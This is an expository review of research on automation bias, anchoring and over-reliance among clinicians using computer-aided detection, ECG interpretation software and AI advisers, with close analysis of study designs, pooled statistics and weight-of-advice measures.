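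The readers recalled only 52 per cent of the cancers. This did not show that CAD had caused the misses, because cancers that a computer misses may be hard for people too. The researchers therefore recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without CAD, and these readers recalled significantly more of the cancers. When CAD had left a cancer unmarked, readers with the tool recalled 21 per cent and readers without it 46 per cent. When CAD had marked the wrong area, readers with the tool recalled 53 per cent and readers without it 66 per cent.

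Both explanations were partly right. Even without CAD, readers missed more than half of the unmarked cancers, so those cancers were difficult to detect. With CAD, they missed another quarter of the unmarked cancers. The researchers had told everyone to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the computer's output. Either some readers did not follow this instruction, or the printout made them reconsider a suspicion they already had.

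Alberdi and colleagues planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, against six of the 19 without it, which should have favoured the CAD group if it had any effect. A difference in general skill would also have affected results on every kind of cancer, but the loss was largest where CAD had failed to mark the right spot. The set contained a far higher share of cancers missed by CAD than readers meet in a clinic, so the experiment shows how a miss affects a reader but not how many cancers go undetected in routine screening.

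False marks are often less harmful than missing ones. Goddard found several CAD studies in which users resisted the tool's errors. In one of them, most false marks fell on places that would not have worried a human reader, who could look at them and dismiss them. A missed cancer has no mark to prompt the reader to examine it, and a printout without marks looks especially reassuring if the tool usually makes many. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* likewise reports that automation bias seems to be strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

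### Wrong readings of the heart

Electrocardiograms (ECGs) are well suited to studying commission errors. Most ECG machines print their own interpretation next to the trace of the heart's electrical activity, so a doctor who doubts the interpretation can check it against the trace.

Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), in *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, had 30 physicians interpret ECGs, some with the computer's reading and some without. When the reading was wrong, the physicians were right in 57 per cent of cases without it and 48 per cent with it. They agreed with the wrong reading in 68 per cent of cases when they saw it, but they also reached the same wrong answer in 35 per cent of cases when they did not. About half of the agreement would therefore have occurred anyway, because doctors tended to misread the same ECGs in the same way as the computer. Counting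 all agreement with wrong readings as automation bias would overstate the bias by a wide margin.

This caution applies to a finding from actual practice. *Black Box Warning* reports that clinicians accepted the computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and that patients in 10 per cent of cases received drugs they did not need. The finding is important because the patients were real, but it does not show how many of these clinicians would have made the same diagnosis from the heart trace alone.

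A wrong computer reading can also change the treatment doctors recommend. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), Southern and Arnsten gave 105 hospital doctors in training a brief description of a patient and an ECG. For 56 of the doctors, the ECG included a wrong computer interpretation, while the other 49 saw the trace alone. Seventeen of the 56 (30 per cent) recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with five of the 49 (10 per cent). The doctors made their choices in teaching conferences and no real patient depended on them, but a threefold difference in recommending an invasive procedure is still substantial.

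*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) found that, in the same task, suggested diagnoses raised doctors' accuracy overall. When the computer offered only one suggestion, a correct one raised accuracy and a wrong one lowered it substantially. The doctors' confidence had little to do with how good their interpretations were, so a colleague could not have identified the misled doctors by how sure they seemed.

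### What the percentages count

Two estimates recur in writing about automation bias. One is that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent, and the other is that clinicians abandon a correct judgement in 6 to 11 per cent of cases. The estimates come from different studies and have different denominators. The 26 per cent figure is also attributed to Lyell and Coiera, but Goddard calculated it by pooling four health care studies that compared decisions after wrong computer output with decisions made without the system. Three of these, by Tsai, Southern and Hillson (1995), tested ECG readings, and the fourth, by Sowan (2006), tested whether nurses noticed errors in drug orders.

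| Study | Wrong decisions with the system | Wrong decisions without it | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 |
| Southern | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 |
| Sowan | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 |
| Tsai | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 |
| Pooled | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 1.26 |

The pooled relative risk of 1.26 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44) means that for every 100 wrong decisions people make without the system, they make about 126 when its output is wrong. It does not mean that wrong advice misleads people 26 per cent of the time. The error rate rose by about 12 percentage points, from 42 to 54 per cent, so most of the wrong decisions in the aided group would have happened without the aid.

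In another setting where experts working alone err in 10 per cent of cases, wrong advice would raise their error rate to 12.6 per cent if the ratio of 1.26 holds, or to 22 per cent if the difference of 12 points holds instead. Four studies with unaided error rates between 26 and 70 per cent are not enough to show which assumption is better. Results from the easy cases, which nurses and students would have got right alone, suggest that even 12 points can be far too low.

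The interval is also probably too narrow. Tsai's 180 decisions per condition came from only 30 physicians. These decisions aren't independent, because a physician who trusts the advice will do so in several cases. Southern's denominators in the table are exactly twice the 56 and 49 doctors who took part, so each doctor seems to appear twice. Sowan's study compared computer-generated with handwritten drug orders, which differ in more than the presence of advice. Goddard fairly describes her analysis as small and indicative, but all four studies point the same way.

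The 6 to 11 per cent is the range across four other studies, not a pooled estimate. In these studies, clinicians answered, consulted a computer, and answered again. The rates of negative consultations were 6, 7, 8 and 11 per cent. The lowest figure comes from Friedman (1999), who tested diagnostic software. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, the published version of the review, describe those 6 per cent as cases in which clinicians overrode their own correct decisions. In another 12 per cent of Friedman's cases, the correct diagnosis appeared only after the consultation, so by this count the software helped twice as often as it harmed.

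These are percentages of all cases, including those in which the clinician's first answer was wrong and so could not be changed from right to wrong. The choice of denominator matters a lot. In Westbrook's study (2005), only 29 per cent of first answers were correct, and in 7 per cent of all cases a correct answer became a wrong one, so clinicians lost about a quarter of their correct first answers. The 36 per cent of negative consultations among Campagner and colleagues' endoscopists becomes 5 per cent of all judgements when counted the same way as Goddard's figures, which is lower than in any of her four studies.

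The percentage of all cases in which clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one helps a hospital estimate how many patients a tool might harm. Measuring how well clinicians resist wrong advice requires the percentage among only those cases where they had a correct answer and then received wrong advice. Goddard's figures can't provide this second percentage. In two of her four studies, Westbrook and McKibbon (2006), clinicians searched electronic information sources instead of receiving recommendations from a system. They may have changed a correct answer because they found a misleading article or misread a good one.

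### A chatbot with planted errors

Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors trained to use AI would resist errors from a chatbot, which, unlike the systems above, writes in sentences. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 and later appeared in the journal *NEJM AI*. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically.

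Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT alongside ordinary medical resources. Half the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in then scored each answer for its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

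The average score was 84.9 per cent with error-free advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The share of leading diagnoses that were correct fell from 90.5 to 76.1 per cent. These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the average loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points.

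No group worked without AI advice, so the trial can't show how much of the difference between groups came from wrong advice doing harm and how much came from correct advice helping the control group. Everyone had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial also can't show whether the course was useful, only that it was not enough to make physicians immune to plausible errors. The researchers have since tested warning signals on 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

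Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu questioned whether Qazi and colleagues should have called this result automation bias. They argued that the trial had shown the ordinary effect of bad information, since a physician who gets wrong advice from a colleague will also make more mistakes, and nobody calls that automation bias. On this view, a drop in scores alone does not show that physicians erred because the advice came from a machine.

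The objection is logical. Suppose a physician's own examination makes diagnosis A three times as likely as B, and a source that is right nine times in ten proposes B. If no other diagnosis is possible and the source's errors are independent of hers, the odds become three to one in favour of B. She should switch, although in one such case out of four she will give up a correct diagnosis. A scorer would count this error as following wrong advice, even though she weighed all the evidence properly. To establish automation bias, researchers have to show that the advice replaced part of the physician's own search for evidence or weighing of it, as they did in the prescribing experiment by recording which drug references were opened. Qazi and colleagues instead measured the quality of the answers.

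In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether physicians treat advice differently when they think it comes from AI rather than a colleague. They showed eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine, who read such images less often. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant received accurate advice in six cases and inaccurate advice in two.

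Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they believed it came from an AI, but they followed it just as readily. The stated source of the advice did not significantly affect diagnostic accuracy among either the radiologists or the other physicians, but the quality of the advice had a very large effect. Radiologists did about 40 per cent better with accurate than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians did about 38 per cent better. Among the radiologists, 28 per cent gave the wrong diagnosis in both cases with inaccurate advice, and another 28 per cent rejected the advice both times. Among the other physicians, 42 per cent were misled both times.

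These results support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu on one narrow point, that wrong advice can mislead doctors just as much when it is attributed to a human. They also show that what people say about a source is a poor guide to how they use it. However, each participant saw only two cases with wrong advice, and the estimates are uncertain enough that the study could have missed a considerable effect of the label on the odds of a correct diagnosis. This study, too, had no unaided group. Research on laypeople has sometimes found a difference between responses to human and automated advice, and Goddard cites work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants initially trusted an automated aid more than a human one.

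The experiment changed only the name of the adviser. The supposed colleague's opinion appeared together with the X-ray, before the physician could form her own judgement. It came with every case, whether or not she wanted it, and she could not ask questions about it. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* notes this difference from usual practice, in which physicians usually consult a colleague after their own first review and the two then discuss the case. A colleague who is asked about a shadow behind the heart, for example, may take another look and withdraw the advice.

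Doctors already mislead each other with wrong advice, so AI should not be compared with perfect independent judgement. But a colleague comments on a few difficult cases, whereas software can put an opinion on every X-ray before anyone has formed a view. Software can also repeat the same mistake for every patient with the same unusual feature, in every hospital that runs it, while colleagues' mistakes vary more from person to person. And because it screens everything, people take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong. The unmarked cancers in Alberdi's study and the missed gauge events in Skitka's have few equivalents in ordinary consultation, where a colleague who has said nothing has usually not seen the patient. The closest human equivalent is double reading, in which each radiologist may rely on the other to catch what she misses.

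Chatbots differ from the older systems in ways that could either reduce or increase automation bias. A physician can question a chatbot and often chooses whether to consult it. But its fluent and assured language may make an error more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. The closest evidence is an experiment by Ong and colleagues, described in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. Their confidence rose with the AI even when they changed a correct answer to a wrong one, and the increase was unjustified in about a third of all cases.

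## Anchoring: how a predicted number pulls an estimate

An expert who gives a number can move part of the way towards a machine's output, while a pilot must either shut down an engine or leave it running. The nurses in Ohio State's experiment rated their concern on a scale, and pathologists and radiologists often report percentages. Psychologists were studying how people shift their estimates towards a number they have seen long before doctors had AI predictions.

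### The wheel of fortune

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune to give participants a number between 0 and 100. The participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in a group that started from 10, and 45 in a group that started from 65. The 20-point difference between the estimates was about 36 per cent of the 55-point difference between the starting numbers, even though everyone had watched the wheel spin. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

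Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from a value and adjust it too little. People can also produce that starting value themselves. In one experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there. Similarly, an expert who has already made an estimate may adjust it too little after seeing a correct AI prediction.

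Anchoring differs from automation bias. A pathologist who studies a slide for five minutes and still ends up too close to the AI's number is anchored, while one who copies the number without looking at the slide shows automation bias. The two overlap when seeing a number early leads an expert to cut the search short, as with the airline pilots who stopped looking for other routes once the software proposed one.

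Researchers disagree about how anchoring and automation bias are related. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) treats anchoring on AI output as a facet of automation bias. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias only by weight: a person overweights the AI's information relative to their own, however thoroughly they have searched. It seems clearer to keep anchoring and automation bias apart, because each occurs without the other. The wheel of fortune caused anchoring without any automation, and the students who missed a gauge event because their aid gave no signal showed automation bias with no number to anchor on.

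### Weight of advice

The usual measure of the pull is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 30 per cent of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. She then sees the AI's estimate of 60 per cent and changes hers to 45. She has moved 15 of the 30 points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight she gave it is 0.5. If 30 per cent was right, the advice added 15 points of error. If 60 was right, it removed 15 points, and if 45 was right, it removed all of her error. The weight is 0.5 in every case because it measures how far the advice moved her estimate, not whether it made the estimate worse.

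The same average weight can also come from very different behaviour. Imagine ten pathologists who all first estimate 30 per cent, then see an AI prediction of 60 per cent, and have an average weight of 0.5. If all ten move to 45 per cent, which looks like anchoring, they all cross a treatment cutoff of 40 per cent but none crosses a cutoff of 50. If five copy the AI and five ignore it, which looks like automation bias, five cross the cutoff whether it is 40 or 50.

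The measure has other defects. It is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, so it misses cases in which an expert stops checking because the AI's number matches hers. It can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the pathologist in the example moves from 30 to 20, the weight is −0.33, and if she overshoots the advice and says 75, it is 1.5. Researchers often clip such values to 0 or 1, which can hide how strongly some people react. When the advice is close to the first estimate, small movements can produce large weights. With a first estimate of 30, advice of 32 and a final estimate of 35, the weight is 2.5.

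Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the size of the change from the first to the final estimate by the sum of that change and the distance between the final estimate and the advice. The score doesn't show whether the estimate moved toward the advice or away from it. If the AI's figure is 60, a pathologist who moves from 30 to 36 scores 6 / (6 + 24) = 0.2, and one who moves away from the advice, from 30 to 20, also scores 10 / (10 + 40) = 0.2.

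### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

Before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA, a pathologist estimates what share of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. If the share is lower than the pathologist thinks, the test can miss a mutation and lead doctors to choose the wrong treatment. Counting the cells takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate by eye, and their estimates vary widely.

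Rosbach and colleagues recruited 25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician member of a pathology staff. More than half of the 28 had over 15 years of experience. Each estimated the tumour cell percentage in 20 image patches without AI, and did so again two weeks later with an AI prediction on the screen. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the patches. The AI was a working model trained on only one of the three image collections in the experiment. It was highly accurate on about half of the patches and made substantial errors on the rest, so the researchers did not have to invent wrong predictions.

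| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone (points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Coefficient for own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Coefficient for AI prediction | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases (points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The AI reduced the average error by a statistically significant amount. To count negative consultations, Rosbach and colleagues used a cutoff of 25 per cent tumour cells, the minimum for one common method of DNA sequencing. An estimate was correct if it fell on the same side of the cutoff as the true value. In 67 of the 560 aided assessments, the expert moved their estimate across the cutoff to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake, but 38 (7 per cent of all assessments) replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

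Rosbach and colleagues call the 7 per cent a rate of automation bias, and it fits the 6 to 11 per cent in Goddard's review. But the rate counts only estimates that the AI pulled across the cutoff. It includes a pathologist who moved from 24 to 26 per cent, though she may have examined the image with care. It leaves out a pathologist who moved from a correct 30 per cent to 60, because both numbers are above the cutoff.

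Time pressure did not make negative consultations more frequent. The average error in those cases was about 8 points larger with the countdown, but this difference could easily be chance, because each condition had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely (the standard error of the difference is about 6 points).

The coefficients in the table come from a statistical model that predicts each aided estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction. Across all patches, the coefficients were 0.55 for the expert's first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's prediction, as if the experts had averaged the two, giving slightly more weight to their own. The countdown shifted the balance towards the AI, raising the average of the 0-to-1 measure from 0.48 to 0.54.

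More experienced participants relied less on the AI. The measure of reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, or by 0.18 between those with under five years and those with over 15, though only two people were in the lowest band. It also fell by 0.03 for each extra point of confidence in the first estimate, on a five-point scale, but this result was only borderline statistically significant. Reliance was 0.08 higher for each extra point of confidence in the aided estimate. That confidence may have led experts to follow the AI, or it may have come from ending up near its number. These results don't show that experienced or confident people were better at rejecting errors, because the measure counts movement towards both good and bad advice.

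A more serious problem is that the weights also include the effect of a second look, because, as with the endoscopists, no group looked twice without AI. Suppose the true share is 40 per cent, a pathologist first estimates 30, and the AI predicts 45. Two weeks later she looks again, ignores the AI's prediction and estimates 40. Her weight of advice is 0.67, although the advice didn't influence her.

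The statistical model doesn't solve this. If both the AI and a second look come close to the truth, the AI's prediction will help to predict the second estimate even if the expert never sees it. If the expert and the AI were equally accurate and made independent errors, and the patches differed widely, both coefficients would be close to 0.5 without any influence from the AI. A countdown that makes first estimates less reliable would also raise the AI's coefficient. The improvement in accuracy suggests that the experts did use the predictions, but 0.44 is probably too high an estimate of how much.

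The same doubt applies to another result in the study. The AI's coefficient was 0.74 when its prediction was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the experts gave poor advice less weight but could not ignore it completely. That may be right, but a prediction near the truth will also be near any competent second estimate, so part of the difference would appear even if the experts could not tell good advice from bad.

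### How much weight advice deserves

Even a perfectly measured weight of 0.44 would not prove bias. A number from a wheel of fortune deserves no weight, but an AI prediction usually contains some information, and a sensible expert should use it. If neither the expert nor the AI tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the weight on the advice that gives the smallest average squared error is

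w = s₁² / (s₁² + s₂²),

where s₁ is the typical size (the standard deviation) of the expert's errors and s₂ that of the AI's. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, and averaging cuts the typical error by about 29 per cent. If the pathologist is typically off by 12 points and the AI by 6, the AI deserves a weight of 0.8. If the AI is typically off by 24, it deserves 0.2.

According to research cited by Rosbach and colleagues, people should move their estimates about 50 per cent of the way toward good, independent advice, but they typically move only about 30 per cent. In one study, general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an algorithm moved 54 per cent of the way on average. Rosbach and colleagues point out that their pathologists exceeded the usual 30 per cent, but that figure describes what people do, and they may give advice too little weight.

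Independence is often the weak point. A pathologist and an AI look at the same image, and both may mistake the same inflamed cells for tumour. If r is the correlation between their errors, the best weight becomes

w = (s₁² − r s₁s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂).

If the pathologist's typical error is 12 points and the AI's is 24, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors reduces the best weight to give the AI's estimate from 0.2 to zero. The AI still does better than guessing, but it adds nothing useful to what the pathologist has seen.

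Even experts who give advice the weight it deserves will make some of their estimates worse, just as a physician who is right to adopt a reliable source's diagnosis will sometimes give up a correct one. To find bias, researchers have to compare the weight experts give to advice with the weight it deserves.

### Two mistakes with chest X-rays

Agarwal and colleagues made this comparison in the study of 227 radiologists that Rajpurkar described at the transplant symposium. They first circulated the study as a working paper in July 2023 and revised it in August 2026. The radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients, gave a probability for each possible finding, and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities and the patient's clinical history.

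In one part of the experiment, 33 radiologists judged the same 60 patients under all four combinations, with at least two weeks between a patient's readings. In another, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The researchers counted a finding as present if five experienced chest radiologists gave it an average probability above 50 per cent, so accuracy here means agreement with that panel.

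The AI had been trained on about 224,000 X-rays and was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, the average distance between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18 per cent, so ignoring the AI does not explain why Rajpurkar reported no average gain. Clinical history, which the AI did not use, did improve their accuracy. The AI helped when it was confident that a finding was absent, and when the radiologist would have been unsure alone. It did harm when its prediction was uncertain, and when the radiologist alone would have been confident that nothing was wrong.

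A person who weighs evidence correctly can't do worse on average because of extra information, since she can always ignore it. The radiologists must therefore have combined the two sources wrongly. To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this model to their answers:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds).

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is if the finding is present than if it is absent. An ideal reasoner calculates this strength given what she already knows from the X-ray, and gives full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and her own (d = 1). The best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far less weight than their own.

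Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. She then sees an AI prediction that is four times as likely when the finding is present as when it is absent. If the AI's evidence is independent of hers, she should move to even odds, or 50 per cent. With the estimated weights, she moves only to about 30 per cent.

The harm came from a second mistake. Radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen, although both came from the same X-ray. The first mistake, giving the AI too little weight, can't explain the harm because it would still move their estimates in the right direction. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability of disease at 40 per cent, while the AI puts it at 30 per cent. Only 10 per cent of all patients have the disease, so the AI's prediction, taken alone, is evidence of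 disease, and she raises her estimate. But if the AI usually gives 60 per cent for shadows like this one, its 30 per cent should lower her estimate. The radiologists' answers fit this pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 per cent, they raised their probabilities on average, although under the researchers' benchmark for correct weighing they should have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues call the low weight radiologists give the AI's advice "automation neglect" and treat it as the opposite of automation bias. Advice can therefore make experts' decisions worse even when they trust it too little. Telling radiologists to trust the AI less would reduce both the harm and the benefit, and they would still count the same shadow twice, once from their own reading and once from the AI's.

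The figure of 0.26 can't be compared with the pathologists' 0.44, which is a share of a distance in percentage points. It also depends on the model. In a version that accounts for the overlap, b was 0.53 and d was 1.02, so part of the discount in the 0.26 is what a careful reader would apply to overlapping evidence anyway. But b was well below d in all three versions the researchers tested. These figures are also averages, and 48 per cent of the radiologists in the sample did better with the AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies the same mistake in theory and likewise concludes that the choice between an expert, an AI and the two together depends on how much their information overlaps and how good the AI is.

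To give advice the right weight, experts also need to know how accurate they are themselves. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from the same 227 radiologists on 15 findings. Their average accuracy was 90.1 per cent without AI and 90.6 per cent with it. Martin also measured calibration, which is how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched their accuracy. Radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 0.5 percentage points more from the AI than others who were equally accurate without it. Those whose accuracy without AI was one standard deviation lower gained about 0.7 points more, when calibration was held equal. These are correlations, so they do not show that teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help, and the calibration result narrowly misses statistical significance when each radiologist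 counts equally.

Experts can change how much weight they give an AI system over months of daily work. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the AI flagged at first and 12 per cent by the second year. They may have learned that the flags deserved more weight, or they may have begun to check them less. Some radiologists rejected half of the flags while others accepted nearly all, so unless their patients differed greatly, some must have given the tool too much or too little weight.

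## Over-reliance: why experts do not notice wrong advice

An expert can follow wrong advice and still have reasoned well. Suppose that a doctor answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80 per cent of the time, that an AI does so 90 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent. A hundred cases then divide like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 72 | 8 |
| Doctor wrong | 18 | 2 |

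The doctor and the AI disagree in 26 cases, and the AI is right in 18 of them (about 69 per cent). If the doctor has no other relevant information about these cases, she should defer to the AI every time. Doing so raises her accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent, even though the AI is wrong in the other 8 disagreements.

Her record would look bad in a study of negative consultations. She received wrong advice in 8 cases where she had the right answer, and she gave up the right answer in all 8. The endoscopists in Campagner and colleagues' study did so in 36 per cent of such cases. Someone who always makes the best available choice can therefore have a negative consultation rate of 100 per cent.

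### Telling right advice from wrong

A doctor over-relies on the AI when she defers to it despite a sign in the case that it is wrong, which she could have used. Suppose that such a sign, perhaps a symptom the AI doesn't take into account, is present in 6 of the 8 disagreements where the AI is wrong and in 3 of the 18 where it is right. She should keep her own answer when the sign is present, because the AI is wrong in 6 of those 9 cases, and defer when it is absent, because the AI is right in 15 of those 17. Following this rule raises her accuracy to 93 per cent.

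A doctor who sees the same symptom and defers to the AI anyway over-relies in all 9 cases that show it. In 3 of them the AI happens to be right, and the other 6 are mistakes she could have avoided. She also makes 2 mistakes in disagreements without the symptom, but deferring was sensible in those cases.

General suspicion, by contrast, can make the doctor less accurate. If she rejects half of the AI's contrary answers at random, she avoids 4 mistakes but makes 9 new ones, and her accuracy falls from 90 to 85 per cent. The AI is right in 18 disagreements and wrong in 8, so rejecting its answers raises her accuracy only if she is more than 2.25 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a correct one.

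The calculation changes if the doctor and the AI tend to err on the same cases. Suppose they are both wrong in 6 cases instead of 2, with the same accuracy. They now disagree in only 18 cases, and the AI is right in 14 of them, so deferring to it when they disagree is even safer. But the chance that an answer they agree on is wrong rises from under 3 to over 7 per cent, and the doctor gets no warning in those cases because the AI agrees. In an interview with MIT IDE, Alex Moehring, who worked on the study of 227 radiologists, suggested training AI systems to focus on information that their users aren't focusing on.

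### Dangerous doses in a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested how well physicians can tell safe advice from unsafe advice. In a simulated intensive care room with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher, 38 intensive care physicians each treated six patients with sepsis. For each patient, they did an examination, chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, and then saw the doses recommended by a supposed AI. The researchers had written these recommendations themselves, and two of the six were dangerously high or low.

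The physicians then had to decide whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation. They would have stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The often-quoted figure of 92 per cent for unsafe recommendations also counts physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion without stopping the dose themselves.

The physicians were almost three times as likely to stop unsafe advice as safe advice. How useful this is depends on how common unsafe advice is. In the experiment, a third of the recommendations were unsafe. If only 50 in 1,000 were unsafe, physicians would stop about 42 of those, but also about 276 of the 950 safe ones, so nearly nine in ten interventions would be against safe advice. Some of these interventions would do no harm, since nobody knows the ideal dose for a patient with sepsis and the physician's own choice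 may be as good as the AI's.

Physicians were well placed to notice unsafe advice. They had settled on their own doses before they saw the AI's, had no time limit, and knew that nobody had yet tested the system on new patients. The unsafe doses were also extreme. Even so, physicians would have let the machine give 17 per cent of them. The weight physicians gave the AI's advice when choosing their own final doses did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, so a physician can stop the machine from giving a dangerous dose and still move her own dose towards it.

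Evidence from less obvious errors is more encouraging. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first evaluated an AI system on the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. Its recommendations improved on the original doctors' decisions overall, but it did significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 American critical care physicians the system's advice on six complex decisions. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent if they had always followed the advice.

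With less prescriptive advice, physicians chose the best treatment in 42.9 per cent of decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues think weak recommendations probably prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment. None of the three percentages is from physicians working without advice, so they might have done better or worse unaided, but they clearly did not follow the advice blindly.

### Sixty patients with meaningless labels

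A doctor may also need many cases to discover that a system is unreliable. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians the evidence they needed to discover this and tested whether they used it. In two online experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. For each patient, they saw a label, supposedly from an AI, that classified the patient as either highly or barely sensitive to an unproven drug. They then decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

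The labels were wrong because the groups did not differ in sensitivity. The drug worked equally well for everyone in one experiment and had no effect in the other. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it.

| | Effective drug | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
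| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "barely sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

When the drug was effective, physicians withheld it from 44 per cent of the "barely sensitive" patients, although it would have raised their chance of recovery from 20 to 70 per cent. Their choices also made the labels look accurate. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 "barely sensitive" ones, but only because more of the "highly sensitive" patients get the drug. A physician who counted recoveries under each label would have thought the AI was right. To discover the error, she would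 have had to compare recovery rates under the two labels among only the patients she had treated.

When the drug was useless, recovery was equally common under both labels, but about 16 "highly sensitive" patients took the drug and recovered, compared with about 8 of the others. A physician who remembered these recoveries but forgot the patients who recovered without treatment would have believed that the label was accurate and the drug worked. The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients, close to 70 in both experiments, suggest that many physicians judged the drug by how many treated patients recovered, without considering how many would have recovered anyway.

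Some of this reliance was reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, so at first they had only the label to go on. Even those who later compared the right patients had little data. With about 27 treated patients under one label and 17 under the other, chance typically shifts the difference between the two recovery rates by about 14 percentage points. A physician who started with good reason to trust the labels could still reasonably think at the end that they had some value.

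Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that physicians may have been sensible to defer to the AI, since doctors learn to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to, but argue that their effectiveness ratings should still have reflected the recoveries. This argument is most convincing for the useless drug, which physicians rated far above zero for both groups. However, no physicians treated patients without labels, and people often credit useless treatments when most patients recover anyway. The AI can therefore account for the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings, but not for all of the physicians' belief that the drug worked.

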